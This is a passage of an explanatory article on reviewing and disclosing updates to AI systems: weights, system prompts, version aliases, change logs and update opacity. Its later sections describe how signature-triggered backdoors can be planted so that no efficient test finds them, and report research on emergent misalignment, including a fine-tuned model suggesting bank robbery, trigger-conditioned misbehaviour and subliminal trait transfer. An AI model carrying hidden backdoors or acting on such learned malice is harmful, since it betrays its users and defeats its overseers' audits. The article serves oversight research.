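# Public review and transparency for AI systems that change quickly

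## How AI systems change and what reviewers can look at

Public review of an AI system means that people outside the company that runs it can find out how the system behaves, check what the company claims about it, and object. Chatbots and other services built on large language models (programs that learn from enormous collections of text to produce text) keep changing after release, so a single review is not enough. The Future Society, a policy organisation, reported in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that the leading companies released only a handful of new models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times.

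Four mechanisms might keep fast-changing AI systems open to review. Developers can publish documents about their models (public disclosure), let outsiders test them (external scrutiny), widen access step by step (staged release), and keep a dated public record of what they changed and why (a change log). How well these work depends partly on the kind of change. Reviewers with access can read changes that people write as instructions or code, but training leaves no readable record of what it changed.

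### Training and weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent text or working code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with software engineering because the model learns its tasks from data instead of following instructions written by people.

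Training has two main stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. The ratings can combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the balance among these signals shapes the model's final behaviour. Further post-training costs far less than starting again, so providers commonly use it to update released models.

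Nobody can simply read off what a model has learned. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after an update can subtract one set from the other. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for openly published models, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changes are scattered across nearly every part of the network. In one version of Tulu 3, a model with about eight billion weights, 81.4% stayed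 the same, so roughly 1.5 billion changed. A reviewer could list every change accurately, but no one could tell from the list whether the model had become ruder or better at algebra. Researchers disagree about how far better tools can solve this problem.

### The layers of a deployed system

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that providers can change many of these other parts without changing the models' weights. Changes to the system's main layers come from different sources.

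| Layer | What it does | Where a change comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn a prompt into an answer | Training; people choose the data and the reward signals |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before every conversation | A person writes it |
| Safety classifiers | Flag or block harmful requests and answers | Usually training; people write the policy and set the threshold |
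| Retrieval | Fetches documents or web pages for the model to draw on | People write the code and choose the sources, whose contents then change on their own |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or operate other programs | People write the code and the permissions |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | A written rule, or a trained model that sorts requests |

Updating a safety classifier can involve both written instructions and training. A provider may write a new policy in plain English and then train a small model to apply it. An outsider could read the policy but would have to test the classifier to find its mistakes. Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save computing, involves neither new instructions nor training. A program rounds the weights, which can slightly change the model's behaviour.

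Even the written parts of an AI system, such as its system prompt, don't fully show how it will behave. The rules of a programming language determine what a line of ordinary code does, but a new sentence in a system prompt takes effect only through the model's weights, and the model may follow it, over-apply it or ignore it. A reviewer who has read the prompt therefore still has to test how the model responds to it.

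### How engineers review a change to ordinary software

A Google book on the company's engineering practice describes a typical routine for reviewing code. An engineer edits the code and uploads the change with a description. A tool produces a diff, which is a list of the lines that differ between the old code and the new. A colleague comments on the diff and the author revises the change, repeating this until the colleague marks it "looks good to me". The colleague is then vouching that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Whoever owns that part of the code must also approve the change. Automated tests catch some of the errors. The exchange stays on file, so an engineer can find out years later when a pattern was introduced and what people said about it at the time.

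The diff makes review feasible by showing only what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) observes that no programmer would audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed only 50. The description explains why the change was made, since code can show what a program does without showing why anyone wanted it. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is one submitted change) requires both the what and the why. It gives "Fix bug" as an example of a bad description because a later reader cannot tell which bug it was or what the author did about it.

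Each release then gets a version number. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a common numbering convention for software, developers may not modify a version after releasing it and must publish any change under a new number. The new number also shows what kind of change was made. Going from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0 means the update breaks something that other programs relied on, while going to 2.4.2 means it only repairs a fault. If a release goes wrong, engineers restore the previous version or reverse only the change that caused the problem.

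### An invented model update, step by step

Suppose a provider's users complain that its assistant rambles. The team collects 5,000 good, short answers, fine-tunes the model on them, and then runs reinforcement learning with an added reward for brevity. The new model is concise, but it has stopped warning people about drug interactions, because those warnings usually came in the last paragraph of a long answer. This example is invented, but the procedure follows the one OpenAI has described for ChatGPT.

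If a reviewer asks for a direct comparison of a model before and after an update, they get a billion or so changed numbers, which people can't interpret by reading. The team can instead share the example answers and reward signals it used in training, and the proportions of each. Reviewers can read these materials, and a careful one might notice, for example, that none of 5,000 example answers contains a warning. But they still have to guess how the training changed the model's behavior.

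A team can state its reason for changing a model much as it can for changing code. "Make answers shorter" accurately explains why the team acted, but it doesn't fully describe what changed, and the team can't fill in the rest because nobody there knows about the warnings. The problem is worse when changes are combined, as when OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then puts them into a single updated model. A programmer who finds a fault after five code changes have gone in together can still trace each line to its author. Model weights contain no such record, so a team that wants to know which adjustment caused a problem may have to train the model again without it.

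A colleague who signs off on code vouches that they understood it. Nobody can do that for a model's weights, so people try the model out instead. At OpenAI, internal experts talk to each new version before launch in what they informally call "vibe checks". A tester would notice the missing warnings only if they happened to ask about two medicines at once.

Developers can easily give the new model a new version number, but it is harder to decide how significant the change is. *Semantic Versioning* requires developers to declare which functions other programs may rely on, and this declaration determines what counts as a breaking change. No provider could list every behaviour that users have come to rely on in a chatbot, and a provider that tried would probably leave out a habit of mentioning drug interactions.

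Finding faults therefore depends mostly on tests. OpenAI tests a candidate model with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, then runs safety tests, and then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Because people write the test questions, the tests cover only risks that someone has already thought of, as Anthropic notes. Software tests have the same weakness, but someone reading the changed lines of code may still catch a fault that the tests missed. In the invented case, the length and accuracy scores look good and users like the shorter answers, so the update goes out.

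Rollback works because the provider can load the old weights again from a file. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for one full rollback of a ChatGPT model in April 2025. As a stopgap, the provider could also add a line to the system prompt asking for drug warnings. An engineer might remove a fault in ordinary code by reversing one commit, but the provider would have to train the model again to remove this fault and keep the brevity.

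### Snapshots and aliases

Outsiders who want to compare two versions first need to know which version they are using. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. A snapshot's name and an alias look alike to a customer's software, since each is a short piece of text in a request.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* shows how easy it is to confuse snapshots with aliases. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to a snapshot and ends with its date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates with the next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though its name looks like the older alias. In 2025, when aliases were still its standard short names, the company typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of its release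 and advised customers to use dated versions in finished products, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Other providers have made more changes behind a single alias. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but not necessarily the rest of the system. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities) can change while the model's name stays the same, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Even customers who have pinned a snapshot can therefore receive what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update, a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure.

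Companies also remove old versions of their models. In June 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would remove several older image models on 1 December (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). Once a model is removed, outsiders who did not save its outputs cannot compare it with the new one.

### The four mechanisms and their readers

Public disclosure covers whatever a developer publishes about a model. The main document is the system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Customers read it to decide whether the model suits their purpose. Researchers and journalists can check its claims, and a regulator can hold the developer to them.

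The model card format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues responded to commercial systems whose faults had been discovered only after release. One example was face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, from intended use to ethical considerations, and wrote two examples, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector. One field was for the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones. They expected a wide readership, including people harmed by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The format has since spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards. Such documents have also become longer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than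 two hundred pages.

In external scrutiny, people the developer does not employ examine the model. Some have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. Others have white-box access and can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. The developer often reads their findings first and can fix faults before release. If the testers publish, customers and regulators get a second opinion on the developer's claims. The findings apply to the version tested, so their later usefulness depends on a chain of custody, a checkable link from that version to the one users are served.

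In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access, looks at what happens, and decides whether to go wider. This evidence is used mainly by the developer's own staff, who can stop or reverse the release while few people have the new version. Outsiders learn something only if they are in the early group or the developer reports the results. One advantage of this method for trained changes is that nobody has to understand the weights. But someone does have to watch for the right thing, and thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed the missing drug warnings.

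A change log helps people who already depend on the system. TAIRC, in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, describes a public agency that tests a model on a Friday and gets materially different answers when it repeats the test on Monday. Without a dated log to check for a weekend update, the agency cannot tell an update from random variation or a flaw in its own test. Some log entries are more useful than others. In the 3 February 2026 entry of its *Changelog*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 now runs about 40% faster and that its weights are unchanged, which gives customers some reason not to repeat every test. In the entries for 24 June and 6 August, OpenAI announces a new snapshot behind the alias chat-latest but does not describe how its behaviour differs, so customers know they need to test again but not which changes to look for.

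## Arguments that trained changes resist review, and the replies

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) at Google warned that learned systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because of entanglement, which lets a small change cause trouble somewhere unexpected. Training fits the weights for all of a model's input signals together, so if one signal starts to behave differently, retraining may alter how the model uses every other one. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and nearly every other adjustment an engineer might make.

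Even a correction can do damage. In one of their examples, an input signal has been slightly wrong for a long time and the model has learned to compensate. Another team then fixes the signal without telling anyone, and the model goes on compensating for an error that is no longer there. In ordinary software, programmers limit how far the effects of a change spread by dividing the code into modules with strict boundaries, so a reviewer of one module can mostly ignore the rest. Such boundaries are hard to enforce in a learned system, because people use machine learning when they can't write down the behaviour they want.

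The slogan comes from experience, and Sculley and colleagues did not measure how far a typical change reaches. A change may often affect very little, but reviewers can't assume in advance that any particular behaviour will be unaffected. Sculley and colleagues suggested partial remedies, including freezing a copy of an input signal until someone has vetted its replacement, and measuring performance on separate slices of the data as well as on average. Engineers can also keep separate models for separate problems, but if they combine the models' outputs, improving one model can make the combination worse.

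### What source code shows

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, argues that disclosing the source code of an automated decision system is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding the system to account. Legal scholars had long called for more transparency about automated decisions, and publishing the source code was the obvious way to provide it.

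Publishing a system's source code is often insufficient because most people can't read code, and experts who can still struggle to predict what a program will do. Machine learning makes this worse because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the code of a learned system shows only the method of learning, while the rule that decides people's cases comes from the data. A bank could train two loan models with the same program and get two different rules. A rejected applicant also can't tell from published code whether the bank used it in their case. And if a system updates itself after every decision, any published rule is out of date as soon as it appears. Chatbot providers mostly change their models in separate releases, so reviewers have a fixed version to examine for a while.

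Disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove some things about a rule while keeping it secret. An agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the rule, before it knows who will apply. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but the agency can't later swap in a different rule that matches it. The agency can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed rule produced a particular decision, without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues described how the US State Department could redesign its diversity visa lottery in this way.

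The same idea could help with a chain of custody for AI models. A provider could commit to a set of weights, and outsiders could check that it was still serving them. This would reveal an unannounced swap, but not how the swap changed the model's behaviour. Kroll and colleagues, who aim to show that an organisation applied one announced set of rules to everybody, similarly concede that the rules may still be bad. They also warn that the methods can be inefficient for some applications.

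### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The arguments above can hold even if the developer is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest developer could hide. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, here a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the answer when an application carries a secret mark. It can then sell applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because marked applications almost never occur by chance.

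The formal definition compares an ordinary training procedure, which returns a classifier, with one that plants a backdoor and returns both a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

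What Goldwasser and colleagues proved depends on the inspector's access:

- **Black-box access.** A dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.
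- **White-box access.** The proof covers two specific methods, random Fourier features and a simple network with one hidden layer. Both begin by drawing many numbers at random. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draws. An inspector who sees the weights, the data and the random numbers still can't efficiently detect the backdoor.

The white-box proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which roughly means detecting a faint periodic pattern along one hidden direction in random-looking data. Its hardness depends on the hardness of lattice problems, which cryptographers also use. For the simple network, the problem is sparse PCA, which means finding a pattern that involves only a few of many variables. An efficient solution to either problem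 would remove the corresponding guarantee.

Developers train large language models by other methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors in other popular training algorithms could also survive white-box inspection. The theorem is also about a trainer who is trying to hide something. In the earlier invented update, the drug warnings were lost by accident. Nobody is hiding the loss, and anyone who asks about two medicines at once can find it. So the theorem gives little reason to give up on reviewing updates from honest developers. But it does mean that an auditor can't certify a model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors just by testing its answers.

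A customer can also supply the random numbers and require the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed procedure, so that the trainer can't use the random draws to hide anything. This works only when the customer is buying computing power and already knows which procedure to run. The customer could instead train the delivered model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive this. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method needs only black-box access, but it works only when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

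Kaneko (2026) narrowed the worry further in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples with chosen labels to the training data. Kaneko argues that if training on 1,000 poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, poisoning can't teach it to the model either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret key was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

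But the defender needs examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have them. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing a trigger, not noticing that one exists. The known cryptographic backdoors enter by other routes, such as tampered random draws or weights the attacker sets directly.

### Update opacity

Honest updates cause a more ordinary problem, which Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, named update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor might accept a diagnostic system's answer for one patient. After the provider updates the system, it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The new version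 may be better overall, but that doesn't show which diagnosis is right for the second patient.

Explaining the current model is not enough to solve this. A map can show a doctor which parts of a scan most influenced today's diagnosis, but not what changed in the model since last month, because it covers only one version. Users also learn from experience when to trust a system. Hatherley cites earlier research in which updates disrupted this learning and users performed worse until they adjusted.

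One objection is that this applies a double standard, since human experts change their minds too. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes by people also cause harm. His example is guidance on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept changing without clear reasons and left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about why their advice changed, and usually influences far fewer decisions than a widely used model. This reply is weaker for chatbots, which readily produce an explanation when asked, though a plausible explanation may be a rationalisation. Hatherley raises this risk about explanation tools in general.

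In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) treat the problem as one of access to information over time, and describe three ways it can arise. The developer may have kept no usable record of the update. A record may exist but be out of the user's reach, because it is buried in technical documentation or would take too long to find during an emergency. Or the user may have the record but be unable to use it because it is too technical, abstract or detailed, as when a clinician is told that overnight retraining shifted a network's weights.

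Better record-keeping and organisation would fix missing or inaccessible records. For trained changes, the harder problem is an unusable record, such as a list of altered weights. Ferrario and Hatherley make this more tractable because, in their view, a user doesn't need a full causal explanation, only enough understanding to recognise what has changed and act sensibly. "The system now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75" could be enough, and a developer can find that out by testing, without explaining any weights.

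### A better average can hide lost answers

Suppose testers ask an old model and its replacement the same 10,000 questions. The old model answers 8,000 correctly and the new one 8,500.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Old model wrong | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The provider can truthfully announce that accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, but the new model is wrong on 400 of the 8,000 answers the old model got right. Hatherley discusses a measure called the compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 7,600 out of 8,000, or 95%.

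Nobody could work out the 400 from the two accuracy figures. To reach 8,500, the new model must gain 500 more correct answers than it loses. The old model made only 2,000 mistakes, so the new one can gain at most 2,000 and lose at most 1,500. The announcement is therefore consistent with any loss from zero to almost 19% of the old model's correct answers. Testers need both models' answers to every question to find the true figure.

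Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about drug interactions and the old model got 800 of them right. The new model gets 300 of those 800 wrong and corrects none of the old model's errors. Its accuracy on drug interactions falls from 80% to 50%, while its overall score still rises to 85%. Sculley and colleagues' slice-by-slice measurements can reveal this drop, but only if drug interactions are one of the slices.

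A few of the 400 losses might have appeared even if the testers had run the old model twice, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Some questions also have no agreed answer to score against, and Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which doctors have no universally accepted definition or test. A developer who insists on keeping old answers usually has to give up some of the improvement, so a rule against any losses might eliminate many of the 900 gains.

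### Deciding which changes to announce

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would backfire, because busy users would miss the important notices among the many unimportant ones. If a provider announces nothing, people keep relying on habits that no longer fit the system. Stopping updates isn't a solution either, since the world changes and an old model gradually stops suiting it.

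They propose that the provider pick several measurements in advance, such as accuracy, stability across groups of patients, and security. The provider would record their values when the system is first deployed and measure them again after each update. If the distance between the new values and the original ones exceeded a set threshold, the provider would have to tell users. This rule covers updates that leave the system within its approved limits. An update that takes the system outside those limits would require a new assessment or a rollback. The EU's AI Act has its own threshold for reassessing high-risk systems, but a change can fall well short of it and still alter how a doctor should read the output.

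The simplest distance is the sum of the changes. Suppose the provider of a hospital system must announce any update whose distance exceeds 0.05. After an update, overall accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The distance is 0.01 plus 0.08, or 0.09, so the provider must announce the update. If the provider had tracked only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and no announcement would have been required. Comparing each version with the original deployment also stops a provider from making a large change in many small, unannounced steps.

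Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical emergency stroke system that has been in use for eight months when new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images it receives. The provider retrains it. Average performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

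With threshold disclosure, the triage software would have shown the doctor a short notice that recommendations for patients over 75 might have changed, with a link to the details. Auditors would get a much fuller log. This largely answers the worry about overload, which justifies limiting what interrupts a doctor at work but not withholding a detailed record from auditors, whose job is to read it.

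The proposal's weak point is the choice of measurements and threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley say that providers must justify both case by case, and they leave testing the disclosure designs to future work. A provider that wants to avoid announcing updates could choose measurements that seldom change. It would at least have to document its decision not to announce an update, and a later reviewer could challenge that decision, but the threshold would still miss changes in anything that nobody measured.

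### Ordinary software also escapes review

People can miss serious flaws when they review ordinary programs. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used internet software that went unnoticed for two years, even though a common programming error caused it and anyone could read the code. Commercial tools designed to find that kind of error also missed it. Reviewers have also overlooked deliberate backdoors for years in security products that experts had examined closely. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

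Review also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Testing can't settle the question either, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

Even so, programmers have options that trainers mostly lack. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but an engineer can write a particular program whose important properties are provable. Some programming languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible, and programmers can trace a fault to particular lines. Readable code does often go unread or misunderstood, as the objection shows, but that doesn't make weights as reviewable as code.

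The contrast has also weakened because AI now writes much of the developers' own code. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark said in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase (Nolan 2026, Fortune). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a figure of 80%, though The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* notes that this could mean AI wrote the lines or only helped with them.

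Volume may matter more to reviewers than authorship. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents arrived. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but people or tools still have to check the extra code. Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly equal by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

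When an AI writes code, a person or another program can still read the diff. But there may no longer be a colleague who understood the change and can vouch for it. If people stop reading most of what they merge, they will depend on tests to check their code, much as they already do for their models.

### Testing without explaining

Some philosophers hold a view called computational reliabilism, which says that a user is justified in accepting a system's output if the process behind it is demonstrably reliable, even if no one can explain how it works. If this view were applied to updates, a developer would be able to release a new model once it had passed rigorous tests.

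Hatherley's main reply is that a system's reliability depends on which patients it is measured on. A system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse on patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. It is also wrong to measure the reliability of the model alone if people use it together with their own judgement. An update can improve the model and still make the doctor and the model perform worse together, at least for a while.

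These are good reasons to test more carefully, but they don't make testing futile. A developer can run both versions on the same cases, count the losses within each group, and study how people perform with the new version before releasing it to everyone. None of this requires explaining the weights. Testing works poorly when nobody thinks to check the affected behaviour or when a trainer has deliberately hidden something.

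For some high-stakes uses, Hatherley would avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough to understand, such as a small decision tree. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate such models are, and in many cases they seem to be just as accurate. They are an option for predicting a diagnosis or a loan default, but no known model that simple can do the work of a chatbot.

### The parts that people write

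People still choose the training data and rewards, and they often write a specification of how the model should act. Kroll and colleagues add that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design decision its makers can answer for. Reviewers can ask about all of these choices, and a developer can't refuse to answer by saying that neural networks are mysterious.

Hatherley suggests that developers publish an "update card" with each new version, covering changes in training data, measured performance, and known limitations and biases. The card might be impractical for a system that changes every other day. It would also describe the model in general terms, while users often want to know why one particular answer changed.

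Training materials reveal less about a model if its behaviour does not follow closely from them, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Hatherley notes that presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If Sculley and colleagues are right about entanglement, a batch of examples meant to shorten answers may also affect something that does not appear in any of them. On the other side, Kaneko's proof describes a case in which the labelled examples are enough to recover a hidden rule, though the defender recovers it by running the training again, not by reading the examples. Researchers can test by experiment whether someone can predict a model's behaviour from its training materials without repeating the training.

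## Experiments on whether training records predict behaviour

To test whether a reviewer could tell from the training materials how a training run changed a model, most researchers fine-tune a model on a small dataset whose full contents they know, then ask it about subjects the data never mentions.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reports that training on bad advice has the same effect. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and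 subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The team also used rewards to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that favoured inaccurate answers in one field, and the model became misaligned in other fields too.

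A competent reviewer would object to a dataset full of insecure code, so these experiments mostly show that reviewers would underestimate the damage. The bad examples also had to be common enough that spot checks would probably catch them. In mixed datasets, misalignment appeared in tests when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure.

Small details of context can affect a model's behaviour more than the answers it is trained on. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding by Betley and colleagues that the effect disappeared if the training prompts said the insecure code was for educational purposes. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it then misbehaved on other subjects only with that trigger. A reviewer who sampled the answers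 without the prompts would see insecure code in every case.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to what the model learned in pre-training. They argue that pre-training text contains many characters, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they would give such advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces the internal features involved to web documents about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, a training run's side effects depend partly on text the model was trained on months earlier, which the run's own records would not include.

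Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly at the largest sizes. Paulo and colleagues trained models from three families on bad advice and found it in every model they tried. The OpenAI team removed it with about 120 examples of secure code, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that similarly quick repairs in its own experiments came largely from differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rescoring the same answers with another judge or threshold also substantially changes the measured amount of misalignment. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other models. If identical data can affect two models differently, a reviewer needs to know about the starting model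 as well as the data.

People who read training examples may also not be able to tell which ones matter most. Paulo and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its test answers were then misaligned. They estimated how much each example had contributed to this, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. The rate fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth, rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth, and barely changed without a random fifth. An automatic rating of how harmful each example looked was less useful than these estimates for identifying the influential ones, which also differed between models. The estimates require a model that has already been trained on the examples, so they can help developers explain a side effect but not predict it.

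### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment the data is at least visibly bad. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that data with nothing wrong in it can also pass on a trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
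2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

No one could detect the teacher's preference for cats by reading the dataset. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for how such traits transfer when teacher and student begin with the same weights. Under certain conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction that makes it more like the teacher in general. They found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights.

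Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it is not strictly necessary. They used families of small models that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. A run counted as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model.

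| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs but is usually slight. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The researchers found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did, though in a much smaller model.

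Developers commonly train models on other models' outputs, so the useful record here is where the data came from. A reviewer who knew which model wrote the numbers the student was trained on, and had read that model's instruction to love cats, would know to ask the student about cats. The reviewer still would not know how much of the preference the student had picked up. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give some teachers a preference. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss.

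### Forecasting side effects from the data

A calculation inside the model might detect a trait that people can't see in the data. *Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper by researchers working with Anthropic, describes such a calculation for traits like sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers record the average activations when the model follows an instruction to be sycophantic, then subtract the average when it follows the opposite instruction. The result is a direction, *v*, that represents sycophancy.

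To judge a dataset, they compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt before training:

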